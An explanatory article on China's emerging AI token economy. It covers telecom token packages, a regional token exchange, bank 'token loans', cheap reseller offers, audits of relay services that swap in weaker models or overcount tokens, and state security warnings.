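China's three state telecom operators began selling token packages at about the same time. TelecomTV's *More than a token gesture?* reports that China Mobile and China Unicom were running local trials when China Telecom launched a nationwide one in mid-May. TechNode's *China Telecom launches trial AI token subscription plans* (2026) lists China Telecom's prices. China Mobile's offer in the table below, for a workspace platform it built with Tencent, comes from TechNode's *China's three telecom giants race into the AI token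 economy* (2026).

| Package | Price (yuan) | Tokens | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, households, smallest | 9.9 a month | 10 million | 0.99 |
| China Telecom, households, largest | 49.9 a month | 80 million | 0.62 |
| China Telecom, developers, smallest | 39.9 a month | 15 million | 2.66 |
| China Telecom, developers, largest | 299.9 a month | 150 million | 2.00 |
| China Mobile, Shanghai | 1 | 400,000 | 2.50 |

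The last column assumes that customers use their whole allowance. Someone who uses a tenth of it pays ten times as much per token.

Whether a package is good value also depends on how the operator counts cached input. If it counts every token alike, the chat exchange from the earlier example would cost about 0.002 yuan on the smallest household plan, less than half of DeepSeek's off-peak price of 0.005 yuan. The twenty-call agent task would cost about 0.20 yuan, more than four times DeepSeek's 0.045. A household that mostly chats would therefore save money with the plan, while the owner of a busy "lobster" would pay less with an API account. The lobster that uses 28.8 million tokens a day would use up the smallest household plan in just over eight hours and the largest developer plan in about five days.

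The operators hope to repeat their success with mobile data, according to Semafor. They already have hundreds of millions of customers and a way to collect small payments, and China Mobile lets buyers in Shanghai pay through their phone bills. Investors welcomed the plans, and China Telecom's Shanghai shares rose 7.7 per cent on 18 May and another 4.4 per cent the next day, as Zhang Yushuo reports in *China Telecom Gains for Second Straight Day After Rolling Out Token Plans*. There is some demand at these prices. Li Lingran, an engineer in Beijing, told Xinhua that he spends more than 200 yuan a month on tokens, more than he spends on his phone.

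On the day it launched the packages, China Telecom founded the China Telecom Token Ecosystem Alliance, whose partners range from token producers to distributors. Shijie Wang notes in his Jamestown article that other companies are competing to run the platforms where tokens are traded.

China Telecom is probably strongest in billing. An operator that sells one allowance for several models can decide which models to include and how quickly each uses up the allowance. A small developer might have to accept poor terms to reach the operator's customers. But China Telecom's power is limited because developers such as DeepSeek also sell directly to anyone who opens an account.

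### What changes hands on Inner Mongolia's exchange

Inner Mongolia, a northern region with plenty of wind and solar power, opened a token trading platform in May. In September the Inner Mongolia Data Trading Centre announced that it had used the platform to sell 2 million yuan's worth of calls to a video-generation model, the first deal to go through the region's data exchange. The deal was much simpler than trading in a market where people buy tokens, hold them and sell them on.

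Inner Mongolia Daily (2026) reported in *内蒙古完成首单词元场内交易* that the seller delivered by opening an API connection and that the buyer pays according to use. The exchange published the offer, matched the two sides, confirmed the terms and settled the payment. The buyer therefore got a service, not reserved chips or a claim it could resell.

| Transaction | What the buyer gets | What the price depends on |
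|---|---|---|
| Renting hardware | Use of chips for a fixed period | Time |
| Token factory or cloud API | Processing on request | Tokens used |
| Telecom package | An allowance of processing | Size of the package |
| Inner Mongolia's first exchange deal | Processing on request | Tokens used |

Because the buyer pays by use, the 2 million yuan may be an estimate or an upper limit. The sum isn't large for video. The marketing head of a Guangzhou company that makes short AI dramas told the People's Daily that tokens cost 1,500 yuan per minute of ordinary drama and 4,000 yuan per minute of high-quality drama. At those rates, 2 million yuan would pay for about 22 hours of ordinary drama or eight hours of high-quality drama.

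The region wants much more business than this. In August, six of its departments issued 18 measures, including cheap tokens for small companies and support for token factories that use Chinese chips (Yang Liu, 2026, *内蒙古自治区出台18条举措促进词元经济高质量发展*). The departments also promised standard trading rules and invited many kinds of suppliers to join the platform (TMTPost, 2026). The measures encourage companies to buy there but don't mention individuals.

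A sale of business data in November shows more of the steps sellers may have to follow. A government institute listed a service that checks whether a company's name, registration code and legal representative match official records. The exchange registered the product, reviewed its legality and published the terms before a buyer from Zhejiang accepted the offer. Inner Mongolia Daily reported the deal as complete when the contract, delivery, payment and certificate were still to come, so a "completed" trade on this exchange doesn't always mean that the buyer has paid.

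An exchange can help small buyers by checking sellers and holding payments until the service works. It is less useful to a company that can open an account with a model developer in a few minutes. The 2-million-yuan deal, made four months after the platform opened, suggests that most buyers still go elsewhere. Xingyun's contract in Hong Kong, worth up to a thousand times as much, was an ordinary agreement between two companies.

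Guangdong opened a similar institution, the Guangdong Token Trading and Service Centre, in Guangzhou on 30 July. Its tasks include certifying that tokens comply with the rules (Securities Daily, 2026, *词元消耗成授信依据 银行积极试水“词元贷”*). Certification could prove more useful than matching buyers and sellers, since banks have begun to rely on companies' token records.

### Token loans

The eastern province of Anhui encourages banks to offer "token loans" (词元贷), according to Xinhua. In the best-documented cases, which come from Guangdong, the bank lends yuan and considers the borrower's token use when deciding how much to lend. Despite the name, it does not lend tokens or accept them as security.

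The loans help companies such as Luo Ruichang's marketing firm in Guangzhou, which has to pay for tokens in advance while its own customers pay late. Luo told the People's Daily that banks used to ask for property as security and that he had to pledge his own. This time the Bank of China lent the company 3 million yuan for three years without requiring such a pledge. A company that bought 300,000 yuan of tokens a month and waited six months for its customers to pay would have 1.8 million yuan tied up at any time.

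The Bank of China's Guangzhou branch lends up to 30 million yuan per company for at most three years. By mid-September one of its sub-branches had approved 28 million yuan in total. China Construction Bank approved 30 million yuan for a maker of connected devices, and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China approved 5 million for a Shenzhen company that trains robots. *重庆首笔科创企业“词元贷”落地* (Upstream News, 2026) reported that the Bank of China lent another AI company 10.5 million yuan in Chongqing.

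Together these come to about 74 million yuan. That is less than 0.002 per cent of Chinese banks' outstanding loans to small and medium-sized technology companies, which totalled 4.15 trillion yuan at the end of June, according to a People's Daily commentary.

Zeng Gang, a finance researcher, told Securities Daily that banks take steady token use to show that a company has real business, which brings in the cash to repay its loan. The weak step in this reasoning is from token use to cash, because a token bill is an expense. Two companies that each spend 100,000 yuan a month on tokens may have token records that look the same, even if one earns 300,000 yuan from the results and the other earns 50,000. Zeng thinks banks don't yet have enough data to know how well token use predicts repayment.

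Borrowers can also fake their token usage. People in the industry told the People's Daily that some sellers alter usage figures and sell the same idle tokens more than once, though Dai Zhijie, an official in Guangzhou's Haizhu district, told the newspaper that API logs are naturally tamper-proof. Even an accurate log can include pointless requests, which cost a borrower little and inflate the token count. A bank would be safer relying on the amount paid than on the number of tokens.

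Li Liulan, who helps run small-business lending at the Bank of China's Guangzhou branch, said the branch compares contracts, token records and payments, and also considers the borrower's accounts and credit history. The main question is still whether the borrower can repay. Li admitted that the bank has no mature risk model for these loans.

The Haizhu district government pays up to 2 million yuan of a company's yearly interest on such loans, and a city scheme shares the banks' losses. Even if most borrowers repay, it will be hard to tell whether banks would have made the same loans without this support.

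### Unlimited tokens for 30 yuan a month

Cheap offers on social media are much riskier for buyers. In April, Huanqiu published a state radio report on sellers who offered a month of unlimited tokens for 20 or 30 yuan, often promising that one API key would work for every programming model.

An offer like this could be legitimate. At DeepSeek's September off-peak prices, thirty yuan would pay for about 6,000 chat exchanges like the earlier example, or 200 a day for a month, which is more than most people need. A seller with a cheap model could make money from light users, as a gym does from members who rarely come.

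But sellers can't keep that promise for agents or expensive models. The lobster in the earlier example would cost nearly 200 yuan a month even at DeepSeek's prices. At Kimi's prices for K3, 30 yuan would cover only about eight chat exchanges a day. A seller who promises unlimited use of a leading model for that price has to limit usage, substitute a cheaper model, use someone else's account or disappear with the money.

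Yu Yi, of the Sichuan artificial intelligence society, told state radio that it is very common for sellers to advertise a flagship model and supply one that is two or three generations old. Ordinary users don't notice because most lobsters write articles, make slides or generate pictures, and smaller models can do much of this work.

Other sellers offer courses that teach people to become "token agents" (词元代理), who resell access for a commission. They claim that anyone can start immediately, and many of their videos use almost identical scripts. Technology bloggers quoted in the report said the sellers probably make their money from the courses, which can cost several thousand yuan. Someone who made tens of thousands of yuan a month from selling tokens would have little reason to train competitors. At a commission of 5 yuan on each 30-yuan package, a student who paid 3,000 yuan for a course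 would need to sell 600 packages to recover the fee.

### Do resellers deliver the model they advertise?

Many of these packages run through an "AI relay station" (AI中转站), a service that forwards a customer's request to a model and returns the answer. Relays can be convenient because one account gives access to many models. They also let people in China use foreign models whose developers don't serve the country. But the relay's operator can read everything the customer sends, and the customer can't see which model the relay uses.

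For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the code published with research papers and found 17 unofficial services, which 187 papers had used. Many of the researchers who used them worked in China or other places with restricted access. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals whose identity the team couldn't verify, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

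The team then bought access to three popular services and tested 24 combinations of service and model. It sent each one carefully chosen questions and compared the answers with a "fingerprint" of the official model. Eleven of the 24 failed, and another three differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API but only about 37 per cent through each of the three services.

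A later audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covered more services and newer models. It tested 20 relays that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. It used questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually got wrong, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst relay answered 41 per cent of the Claude questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly.

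A low price is therefore a warning sign, but not a reliable test. With only 20 services, a gap this large between the two groups could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The method often missed a closely related substitute when a relay used it for only a quarter of requests, so a relay that passed could still be cheating. Some relays may have failed because they added their own instructions or changed the settings, not because they swapped the model. In a repeat test 11 to 18 days later, seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a warning.

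The audit also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. The researchers could compare their account balance before and after the test on six relays, and all six had charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of these six was also among the five that reported extra tokens, so its customers paid for those too.

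Extra tokens can easily cancel out a discount. Suppose a relay charges half the official price but adds 4,200 tokens to a request of 1,000. The customer pays for 5,200 tokens at half price, which is the same as paying for 2,600 at full price, so the input costs 2.6 times what the official provider would charge. The extra tokens may be real, for example if the relay adds long instructions to every request, but the customer didn't ask for them.

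Neither audit measures how common these problems are across China. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English-language sites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent all their requests from the United States. Zhang and colleagues tested only three services. Chinese buyers who pay 30 yuan to a stranger on social media probably run a higher risk of these problems, since such sellers have less of a reputation to lose.

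### The Ministry of State Security's warning

On 7 April, less than two weeks after the terminology committee recommended *ciyuan*, the Ministry of State Security warned the public that tokens carry risks of theft, forgery and fraud, according to *China warns of digital AI 'token' risks* (Yang Zekun, 2026).

Only the third is clearly about AI tokens. The ministry described social media accounts that sell cheap or unlimited token packages and recruit people to resell them. It rightly advised that tokens aren't an investment.

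The warning about theft makes sense only for login tokens, and so does the idea of forgery. A weak website may accept a fake login token, but AI tokens are not used to pass security checks.

The ministry nevertheless cited China's 140 trillion daily token calls to show how large the danger had become. That figure does not measure how many login tokens exist or how many of them criminals steal.

News coverage, including the state radio report, spread the confusion, and China Daily wrote that the ministry regarded tokens as "digital credentials". The confusion probably came from translation. Once *ciyuan* became known as the Chinese word for "token", writers also used it for the English word's other meanings, although the committee had limited the name to AI.

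AI tokens are linked to stolen credentials through the API key. Anyone who steals a customer's key can send requests that use up tokens and leave the customer with the bill. Huang Liyuan, a technology executive in Wuhan, told state radio that sharing a key with a swindler is like handing over a bank account. Huang Daoli, a researcher at an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, told Yang Zekun that people should stop treating keys as mere technical settings. Both are right, but their warnings apply to keys, not to the tokens themselves.

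The mix-up makes the advice less useful. Someone who wants to buy a cheap package needs to know who runs the service, which model it uses and how it counts tokens, and advice about protecting a password doesn't help with that.

On 8 June the ministry published a second, better warning, this time about relay stations. According to CCTV, the ministry said that some relays sell users' data to other AI companies for training, pass off weak models as strong ones, hide malicious code or send data abroad without permission. It advised people to remove sensitive information from their requests, change their keys regularly and stop using a service if they saw unexplained charges.
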